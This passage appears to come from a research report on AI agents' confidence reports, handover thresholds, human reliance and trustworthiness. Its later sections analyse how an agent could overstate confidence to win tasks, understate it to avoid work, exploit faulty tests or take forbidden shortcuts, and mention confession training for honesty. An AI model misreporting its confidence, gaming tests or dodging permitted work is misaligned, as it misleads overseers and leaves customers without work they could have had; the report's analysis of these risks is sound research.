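*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) also passes single steps from a small model to a large one, but it chooses the threshold to fit a budget. The large model would take over about five steps per task in 100 calibration runs. This controls spending but does not bound errors. In the household simulation ALFWorld, handing over about 15% of the steps was enough to match the large model's success rate.

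Much of that gain didn't depend on which steps the system handed over. With one pair of models, the system completed 81% of tasks when it handed over its most uncertain steps and 77% when it handed over steps at random. The large model alone completed 78%.

Piatrashyn and colleagues also point out that handovers undermine the calibration of their threshold, which they chose from runs in which the small model took every step. Once the large model takes some of the steps, the small model reaches situations that those runs didn't contain. Farzaneh and Simeone avoid this problem by keeping handovers on during calibration.

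### What models do when they can hand over

Language models use very different thresholds for handing over a decision when nobody sets one for them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Each prompt included a simple rule from the data and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person.

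For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its decisions. The last column of the table shows how bad an error would have to be for that threshold to be right, calculated by applying the formula $1 - H/F$ in reverse.

| Model | Accuracy at which it hands over half the time | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
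| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

For the last two models, the fitted line still predicts a handover more than half the time at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor developer explains the differences, since GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are 38 points apart. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't mention costs. But a company that replaces one model with another could see far more or far fewer handovers with the same instructions.

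The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a handover, so a model should hand over when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
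| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

To choose well, Qwen needed both the costs and the chance to reason about them. Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a handover. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, even on film preferences, which the training examples did not cover.

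This result reflects the model's arithmetic more than its self-knowledge, because the prompt supplied the probability. When the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. Even that share overstates the model's ability, because some of the choices don't require an accurate figure. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 95%, so any figure in the model's usual range leads to a handover. When an error was only four times as bad, the exact figure mattered, and the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. An agent on a real task has to estimate the probability itself, and the contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues showed that inflated estimates lead to bad choices even when a model acts on them fairly consistently.

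### Questions from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how often agents stop in ordinary use, based on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5% of its turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

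Claude asked questions more often on harder tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. As this report uses the terms, the finding is closer to evidence of discrimination than of calibration, because it doesn't show how likely Claude was to fail when it asked or when it didn't.

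An agent may also stop when it is confident that it can do the task, so a stop can't be read as a confidence report. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. An agent may be almost certain that it can build either of two designs but not know which one the customer prefers. It should ask, even though it would report a chance close to 100% of building a working program.

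Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. In about a third of them, people supplied missing technical information or corrections. In others, people had already received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

### "I don't know" in radiology

RadLE 2.0, a test from Ashoka University in India, scores a model's decision to leave a diagnosis to someone else. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the test gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. A model states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

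The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but its errors put its score below Claude Fable 5's. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate handover index, which combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success at passing on uncertain cases. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases, especially open-weight models and those built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

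Accuracy had improved quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini scored 51% on the first version of the test, trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. The test's cases were deliberately difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to accuracy on routine scans.

The scoring rule is more lenient than a hospital might want. Because its gains and losses are equal, a model benefits from answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a missed diagnosis is ten times as bad as asking for a second opinion, that threshold should be 90%. The rule also may not reward honest confidence reports, as a proper scoring rule would. If lower confidence reduces the gain and the loss in proportion, a model with a 55% chance of being right scores best on average by claiming full confidence.

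### Too many handovers

An agent can avoid nearly all its own failures by handing over every task, but then it saves nobody any work. With the costs from the start of this section, a task with a 97% chance of success costs 3 on average if the agent continues and 10 if it hands over. Handing over 1,000 such tasks would waste 7,000 units, the cost of 70 failures.

The burden of a handover also depends on how many there are. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks a day and its supervisor has time for 20. If it hands over 50, urgent cases wait behind trivial ones, or the supervisor approves work without reading it. The agent should hand over the 20 tasks it is most likely to fail, as long as its confidence in each is below the threshold. That choice depends mainly on how its reports rank the tasks, as it did with reporter C.

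Some failures also do more harm than others. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that applied the same strict threshold to every action would ask permission to edit a draft as readily as to send it. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the case for a threshold that rises with the potential harm also supports it.

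### Missing outcomes

Excessive caution is hard to correct because nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded at a task it handed over. For example, an agent might hand over every task it rates below 90%. If it is overconfident about the tasks it keeps, failures will accumulate and recalibration can lower its reports. But if it would succeed at 95% of the tasks it rates at 80%, no record will show this, and it will go on handing them over. A curve fitted to the tasks it kept can estimate its success rate on the others, but only by extrapolating from tasks it rated more highly.

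Handovers during the work cause a different error. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, but would complete only 60 of them on its own. A supervisor watches and takes over 30 runs that seem to be going badly, of which 25 would have failed and 5 would have succeeded. The agent finishes the other 70 and succeeds on 55, or 79%. Its reports therefore look almost perfectly calibrated, although they are 20 points too high. If the company removes the supervisor because of this record, the success rate will fall to 60%.

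Counting all 30 interventions as failures would instead underestimate the success rate, at 55%. A better remedy is to let the agent finish a random sample of the tasks people took over, in an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. If it finishes 10 of the 30 and succeeds on 2, each of the 10 represents three tasks, so an estimated 6 of the 30 would have succeeded. The estimated overall rate is then 61%, close to the true 60%. The sample has to be random because a supervisor who picked the most promising runs would reintroduce the bias.

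Shaikh could measure the value of handovers because both models attempted all 257 programming tasks, and each task had tests that determined whether the answer was right. A company can do the same with a sample of code repairs, using some extra computing. This method doesn't work when success depends on how a customer would respond to an email that the agent never sent.

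## Do confidence reports help people rely on agents appropriately?

In experiments, confidence reports readily change how much people rely on an AI system. They are less effective at helping people rely on it at the right times, and they often don't improve the final decisions. The clearest benefits come from two simulator experiments, one with a robot and one with an aircraft, in which the reports warned of problems that people could act on.

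### What people trust and what they do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Trust and reliance don't always match. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, and a tired supervisor may approve a patch she doubts because forty more are waiting. A survey of trust therefore can't show whether people relied on an agent appropriately.

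People over-rely when they depend on a system that is failing. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't step in. People under-rely when they reject a system that works, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns these ideas into two rates, using only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person doesn't switch to. Both rates are necessary because someone who never switches has an over-reliance of zero but an under-reliance of 100%.

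Lee and See also distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in trust. Even a perfectly accurate confidence report helps little if the person reading it treats 60% and 95% in much the same way.

### A robot and a cockpit

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Everyone did some tasks without a confidence report and some in which the robot first reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". The reports were based on a FaMSeC outcome score for some participants and were random for others.

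Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with no reports (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance level implies, because the test treated 904 tasks as independent even though each participant did several.

People also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, which is not always an improvement. Each task began with 5 points. People lost all 5 if they hit a crater and 3 if they gave up, so giving up was worthwhile only if the chance of success was below 40% (ignoring the small deduction for driving manually).

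Trust in the robot hardly changed. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose by about 0.13 and 0.05 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics, and neither increase was statistically significant. The same ratings were at least one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well than when it chose half its moves at random.

The reports had a clearer effect on how much control people gave the robot (measured as the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total). But people tended to follow the random reports too, and people who follow any report benefit only if the reports are accurate. Israelsen and colleagues describe similar findings from other experiments with FaMSeC reports, including one with a physical robot.

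A report made before departure can't reflect trouble that develops on the way. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested continually updated reports on 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half had a display that, according to a presentation hosted by the defence-industry association NDIA, showed the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

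Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. Instructor pilots can use such a warning well because they can see how the aircraft is behaving and know what else to try.

### Better reliance without better decisions

A person who has nothing to add can't improve on the AI's answers, however well they understand its confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use a model's. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.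 Some participants also saw a well-calibrated confidence report, which gave the number of times out of ten that the model was right on similar cases.

People with the reports chose the model more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains after accounting for the other effects), calculated from the reported statistics, was about 0.07 for the overall increase and 0.20 for its dependence on confidence. People relied on the model more selectively, but the final predictions were no more accurate. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

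The likely reason is that cases the model found hard were hard for people too. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, even the lowest. An invented example with the same overall accuracies shows why this matters:

| | First half of cases | Second half of cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Person A | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Person B | 55% | 75% | 65% |

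Person A does best by accepting every answer from the AI, which gives 75%. A confidence report can't change that choice. Person B should accept the AI's answers in the first half and override them in the second, which gives 82.5%. If $a_i$ and $h_i$ are the accuracies of the AI and the person on group $i$, and $w_i$ is that group's share of the cases, the best they can do by choosing between the two answers group by group is

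$$\sum_i w_i \max(a_i, h_i).$$

To make the right choice for each group, people also need a sound estimate of their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. An AI's report can distort this estimate. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence the AI states. An overconfident person who works with a still more confident AI therefore becomes more overconfident.

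Some results are more favourable. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence significantly improved reliance. People agreed with it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Written and visual explanations had no significant effect.

The people who supervise agents may also know more than participants in online experiments. One of Kaddour's repairs depended on a particular browser setting. An engineer who knew the setting's name could have supplied it after a report of low confidence, but another copy of the same model probably couldn't have.

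### Overconfident and underconfident advice

The experiments so far used calibrated reports or random ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested reports that were too high or too low on average. People decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

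Each of two experiments had 126 participants, 42 for each kind of AI: overconfident, underconfident and well calibrated. In the second experiment, participants first learned which kind they had. They also received feedback during ten practice tasks, unlike participants in the first experiment. Nobody received feedback during the 30 main tasks.

| AI's average confidence | Told about its calibration? | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Noticed the bias |
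|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 59% | 12.5 | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 46% | 8.0 | 74% |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 45% | 7.0 | 76% |

A bias of only ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Without help, most people thought the biased AI was well calibrated. Overconfidence led them to adopt more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice. Each effect was about one standard deviation.

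The disclosure helped people notice the bias but didn't significantly improve their decisions. People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. They also trusted its answers less, although they were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people see overconfidence as arrogance and think less of the AI as a whole because of it.

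The wording of the disclosure may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have corrected too far. A table of past success rates for each level of confidence would have shown them how much to subtract.

People can work out such a correction for themselves if they see enough results. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested 200 people, who saw an AI judge which colour of moving dots was more numerous. They guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Between the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds, correct guesses rose from 55% to 87% among people with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% among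 those with an underconfident one.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with a curve much like Platt scaling. If the AI reports confidence $c$, a person takes its real chance of being right to be $v$, where

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its reports. On average, $b$ started at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.69. A person with those values would read a report of 50% as 65% and a report of 10% as 29%. After each result, the person shifts both values in proportion to the error.

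People found it much harder to learn the pattern when the experimenters reversed the reports so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In the later rounds, 44% of these participants guessed correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

The reports in this experiment separated right and wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have guessed correctly 97% of the time. Real agents' reports are less informative. With reports like those of Kaddour's software agents, people could learn to discount the figures overall, but they could not learn which patches to check.

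### How people read a report

Readers often treat a long or fluent answer as a sign of certainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge how likely answers from three language models were to be right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their judgements separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities, which people didn't see, had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities.

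The researchers then varied the explanations. People gave the highest ratings to "I am sure", lower ratings to "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest to "I am not sure", so they understood the order of the phrases. They also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, but longer explanations did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence.

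When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities, participants' ratings became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to answer those questions themselves, which put them in the position of person A. The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. People used to more accurate answers might overrate the models' accuracy on such questions for that reason alone.

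Other features of an answer can mislead in the same way. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

People also interpret words for probability differently. If one supervisor takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, and the job requires 75%, only the first will check the work. Small changes in wording can matter too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal "there is an uncertainty". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) casts more doubt on such hedges, and describes a study in which people accepted fewer answers but were no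 more accurate.

A number avoids the ambiguity of "likely", but people still respond to how an interface presents it. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. The others saw one confidence number for the whole answer, a number for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

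Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. Confidence figures for each step led people to open links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, perhaps because the diagram of the argument already felt like a check. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. The researchers calculated the figures differently for each display, so the results may partly reflect the quality of the figures and not only their form.

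Seeing an agent fail can affect people's reliance on it more than many accurate confidence reports do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on stated confidence.

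Such a reaction can be excessive. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that an agent's "90%" means 90% or 60%. Twelve successes in a row favour 90% by $(0.9/0.6)^{12}$, or about 130 to 1. A failure is four times as likely if the true figure is 60%, so one failure reduces the odds only to about 32 to 1. The supervisor should remain fairly confident in the reports, even if the failure is much easier to remember than the successes.

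Frequent warnings create the opposite danger, because people who check several false alarms in a row may stop acting on later warnings. Suppose an agent fails at 50 of 1,000 tasks, and a warning appears on 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes. These rates give an AUROC of 0.80, better than the software agents achieved, but the supervisor still receives 230 warnings, of which only 40 are for tasks that failed.

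The NDIA presentation draws on work by Okamura and Yamada to recommend showing a cue only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. This need not conflict with the pilots' display, since glancing at a gauge is less disruptive than hearing an alarm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

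### Operators, managers and the people affected

An operator has to decide about the current task, often quickly, and needs to know whether the risk has just become high enough that they should act. Many current tools don't suit that situation. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observes that tools for overseeing agents are generally designed for users who have time to inspect carefully, whereas users often face short waits of unpredictable length.

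A manager sets an agent's permissions before the agent does the work. If the rule is that the agent may merge its own patches whenever it reports at least 90% confidence in them, the manager needs to know how often such patches work and how many there will be. The confidence reported for any single patch matters much less.

In the nearest evidence, a study by Zhang and colleagues, half of the participants had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. Confidence reports guided them as well as they guided the participants who saw the prediction. But these participants still decided case by case and learned each result, while a manager's rule may cover hundreds of tasks before anyone reviews it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing whether reliability estimates from an agent's record would calibrate users' trust better than the agent's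 own statements do.

People affected by an agent's work may never see its confidence report, so the report can help them only through what others do with it. Suppose a company loses 10 units from a handover and 20 from a failure. By the formula $1 - H/F$, its agent should continue whenever the chance of success is above 50%. If a customer also loses 80 units from each failure, the threshold based on everyone's losses is 90%. At a calibrated 70%, the agent continues under the company's rule, and the customer bears most of the risk. In the grid-world and income experiments, by contrast, any lost points or money came from the people who acted on the reports.

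### Agents that run for hours

Very little of this evidence concerns agents that work for a long time. Participants typically spent about nine minutes on the dots experiment, 24 on the medical questions and half an hour on the income predictions.

Two studies from 2026 involved people overseeing language-model agents. In one, *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results, but often not the tests or results that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. A visible failure could make them look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. A report that identified the doubtful part of the work might help such people more than a single confidence figure.

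*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. The participants were all employees of one large technology company, and they checked one system's work after it was finished. Neither study shows whether confidence reports during a run lead people to step in at the right time.

Experience may not solve the problem quickly either. The participants who learned to correct an overconfident AI saw 50 results in about nine minutes. A supervisor who follows one agent through four-hour tasks would see 50 results only after 200 hours of the agent's work.

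## When is an agent's own report a sound reason to trust it?

An agent's confidence report is a sound reason to rely on the agent if its earlier reports on similar tasks matched outcomes that someone else checked, and if it had nothing to gain by misreporting. Philosophers have reached related conditions by asking what makes a person trustworthy. Two of them, Katherine Hawley and Karen Jones, treat self-knowledge as central to trustworthiness, and their work is the best case for wanting agents to report on themselves.

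### Commitments and signals

Hawley (2020), in *How To Be Trustworthy*, argues that a trustworthy person avoids commitments that she will not fulfil. *Trustworthiness*, a chapter of her book on the subject, adds that this takes caution before making a commitment and diligence afterwards, whatever the person's motives. Dishonesty is therefore only one way to be untrustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes a kind person who misses deadlines because he can't refuse requests, and another who overestimates his own skills. Both are untrustworthy even though neither lies, and an overconfident coding agent resembles the second.

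The opposite vice is over-caution. Some people avoid broken promises by offering only to "try" to meet a deadline, or by never volunteering for anything, and Hawley finds them incredibly annoying too. A confidence report can help an agent avoid both vices. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a repair can report that figure and let the customer decide, whereas a plain yes may mislead her and a plain no may deprive her of a repair that would probably have worked.

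An agent that reports a confidence figure commits itself to the figure's accuracy. Hawley treats an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks in the act of speaking. If we extend this idea to probabilities, one failure on a task rated at 70% breaks no promise. But if only 40 of 100 tasks rated at 70% succeed, the agent has broken its promise many times, even though nobody can identify which reports were false.

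On Hawley's account, someone can stay trustworthy by making almost no commitments. But Hawley adds in the same chapter that people who take a job or make friends commit themselves to taking on more, which limits how far they can avoid commitments. By analogy, an agent that a company deploys to repair software fails in its role if it reports 5% confidence for every repair to avoid the work.

Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, starts from the fact that people depend on each other and can respond to that dependence. On her account, B is trustworthy towards A in a domain if B is competent in it and would treat A's reliance on B as a compelling reason to act. B must also recognise what A is relying on B to do. An agent that passes a customer's tests by a forbidden shortcut fails this requirement, even if it forecast the test result accurately.

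Jones calls this basic trustworthiness and thinks that we usually want more. A competent and willing person is of little use to us if we can't tell that she is. "Rich" trustworthiness therefore also requires her to signal reliably where others can count on her. To do this, she must judge her own competence well enough to avoid claiming skills she lacks or hiding skills she has. In the terms used for confidence reports, she should be neither overconfident nor underconfident, and she should be able to tell the tasks she can do from those she can't.

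Jones's account gives little support to a bare number, though. She wants people to signal their trustworthiness through what they do instead of what they say, and she borrows a point from the philosopher Annette Baier about the words "Trust me!". Listeners who already trust the speaker don't need them, and other listeners will ask for a reason. The same applies to a "90%" from an unfamiliar agent, but the agent's past results could give listeners a reason to believe it. Jones also notes that certification boards, watchdogs and friends help people to see their own abilities accurately, so even humans rarely assess themselves accurately without help.

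### Reliance without trust

Many philosophers would object that nobody can properly trust an AI agent, only rely on it. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, illustrates this common distinction with a tent. We rely on the tent to keep us dry, but if it leaks we should not resent it, although we might resent the person who promised to mend it. Trust adds something to reliance that makes betrayal possible. People may rely on a colleague who always brings too much lunch for leftovers, but she does not betray them if she packs less one day. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley thinks it is a commitment, while others think it is goodwill.

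Jones's condition is even harder for an agent to meet. She argues that people who meet our expectations only from fear or self-interest are not trustworthy, and takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends army funds to the merchant Trifonov, and both profit while the arrangement lasts. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies the arrangement ever existed. He had acted as if he cared about the officer's expectations because it served his interests.

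An agent that learned to report accurately because training rewarded it is only partly like Trifonov. He reconsidered his interests when the officer left, whereas a model keeps the habits it learned when the rewards stop, unless further training changes them. But those habits may depend on features of the training tasks that real tasks lack. To find out, one has to score the agent's reports in actual use.

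Hawley's work on groups suggests that we can hold people responsible for an agent's reports without settling whether the agent is capable of commitment. She tentatively concludes that we need only call a company or a committee reliable, not trustworthy. She argues that a group's statement is like a reading from a complex machine. Nobody need personally vouch for the reading, but we can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy. We can even resent them without knowing who they are, as we resent whoever sprayed graffiti on the front door. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof, but draws on Bennett's own idea of commitment to defend the distinction between trust and reliance for groups.

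A confidence report is much like a machine reading. If "trust" means only justified reliance, most of Hawley's and Jones's practical advice still applies. An agent should not take on work it can't do or avoid work it can do, and it should make its limits known. Engineers already use the word in roughly this sense. Abeywickrama and colleagues call an autonomous system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones, and they add that people must be able to see that it is safe.

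If an agent can't take responsibility for its report, it doesn't betray us when the report is wrong, and any complaint has to go to the people who built, sold or deployed it. We also have less reason to believe the report. Some philosophers hold that a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim gives the listener a reason to believe it beyond the evidence of her reliability. With such an agent, we have only the evidence of its reliability. Hawley cites an argument by Deborah Tollefsen that we have no default entitlement to believe what groups tell us without evidence that they are reliable. The same should hold when an agent reports 90% confidence.

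Jones criticises Diego Gambetta's definition of trust, which reduces it to a probability, because it puts fear, habit, vanity and virtue in one category and so can't explain why anyone is dependable or how to make more people dependable. A customer deciding about one patch can do without that explanation, but a company that plans to use an agent for years needs to consider why it is reliable, since the reasons affect whether that reliability will last.

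### The report as evidence

Suppose, then, that a report is evidence like any other. Its strength depends on how much more often the agent gives that report when it is going to succeed than when it is going to fail. In odds form, with $r$ for the report,

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid r)}{P(\text{failure} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{success})}{P(r \mid \text{failure})}.$$

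Suppose an agent succeeds at 35 of 100 tasks. If it reports at least 90% confidence on 70% of its successes and 60% of its failures, such a report should raise our estimate of its chance of success from 35% to only 39%. If it gave such reports on only 10% of its failures, the estimate should rise to 79%. The reported confidence is the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the agent's record can't tell how much to trust the report.

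An agent may also misjudge its work for the same reason the work failed. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 70 work, 20 fail because it misunderstood the request, and 10 fail because of slips in the code. It reviews them, finds eight of the slips, and reports 95% confidence in each of the other 92 patches. Only 70 of those 92 work, or 76%. The review helped, but it couldn't reveal the misunderstandings because the agent compared each patch with its own reading of the request.

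A second copy of the same model would probably repeat the misunderstanding. A different model may help, though the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about another model's patches as well as their own. A customer who tries the patched program provides independent evidence of whether it works.

An agent's self-assessment can still be useful. A person can often recognise a correct answer that she struggled to find, and the web-search agents described earlier ranked their finished answers well once they could compare them with the clues. An agent's report deserves the most weight when the agent can check its work without relying on the understanding that produced it, for example by running a calculation in reverse, and the least when the doubt is about what the customer meant.

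### Reasons to misreport

A report may be inaccurate because the agent gains from the error. Suppose a company gives its agent a task only if the agent reports at least 90% confidence, and the agent earns one point for each success. On a task with a 60% chance of success, an honest agent reports 60% and earns nothing. If it reported 90%, it would get the task and earn 0.6 points on average.

A proper scoring rule does not automatically remove this incentive. Suppose the company also subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared error of the report on every task that the agent attempts. With a true probability of 0.6 and a report of 0.9, the expected reward is

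$$0.6 - \lambda\,\bigl[(0.9-0.6)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4\bigr] = 0.6 - 0.33\lambda.$$

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, the agent earns 0.27 by overstating and still earns zero by being honest. The penalty deters the agent from overstating only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.8.

The proof that honest reporting is the best policy assumes that the report affects only the score. Here the report also determines who gets the task. This problem doesn't arise in the training experiments described earlier, because the model answers every question whatever confidence it states. A developer can restore that condition by having the agent also attempt the declined tasks in an isolated copy, with the same rewards for success and accuracy.

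An agent has the opposite incentive, to understate its chances, when it is penalized heavily for failure but not for handing a task over. If success earns one point and failure loses ten, an agent with a 90% chance of success loses 0.1 points on average by trying. It does better by reporting a low figure and passing the task on, even if the customer would have accepted a 10% risk of failure. An agent that avoids work for any other reason has the same motive. Understatement is also harder to detect than overstatement, because a declined task usually leaves no outcome to check.

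Even a well-designed score works only if the recorded outcomes reflect whether the work succeeded. If the tests are faulty and the agent has learned to exploit them, a report of 95% may get a nearly perfect score on work that the customer can't use. The agent's training must also optimise that score. A company that calculates Brier scores for a monthly dashboard learns how accurate the reports were, but gives the agent no incentive to report accurately unless those scores influence later training or the choice of agent.

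People face these incentives too. A vendor whose product reports 95% confidence may win a contract over a more honest competitor whose product reports 80%, if the buyer checks neither figure.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for good work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or ambiguities. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

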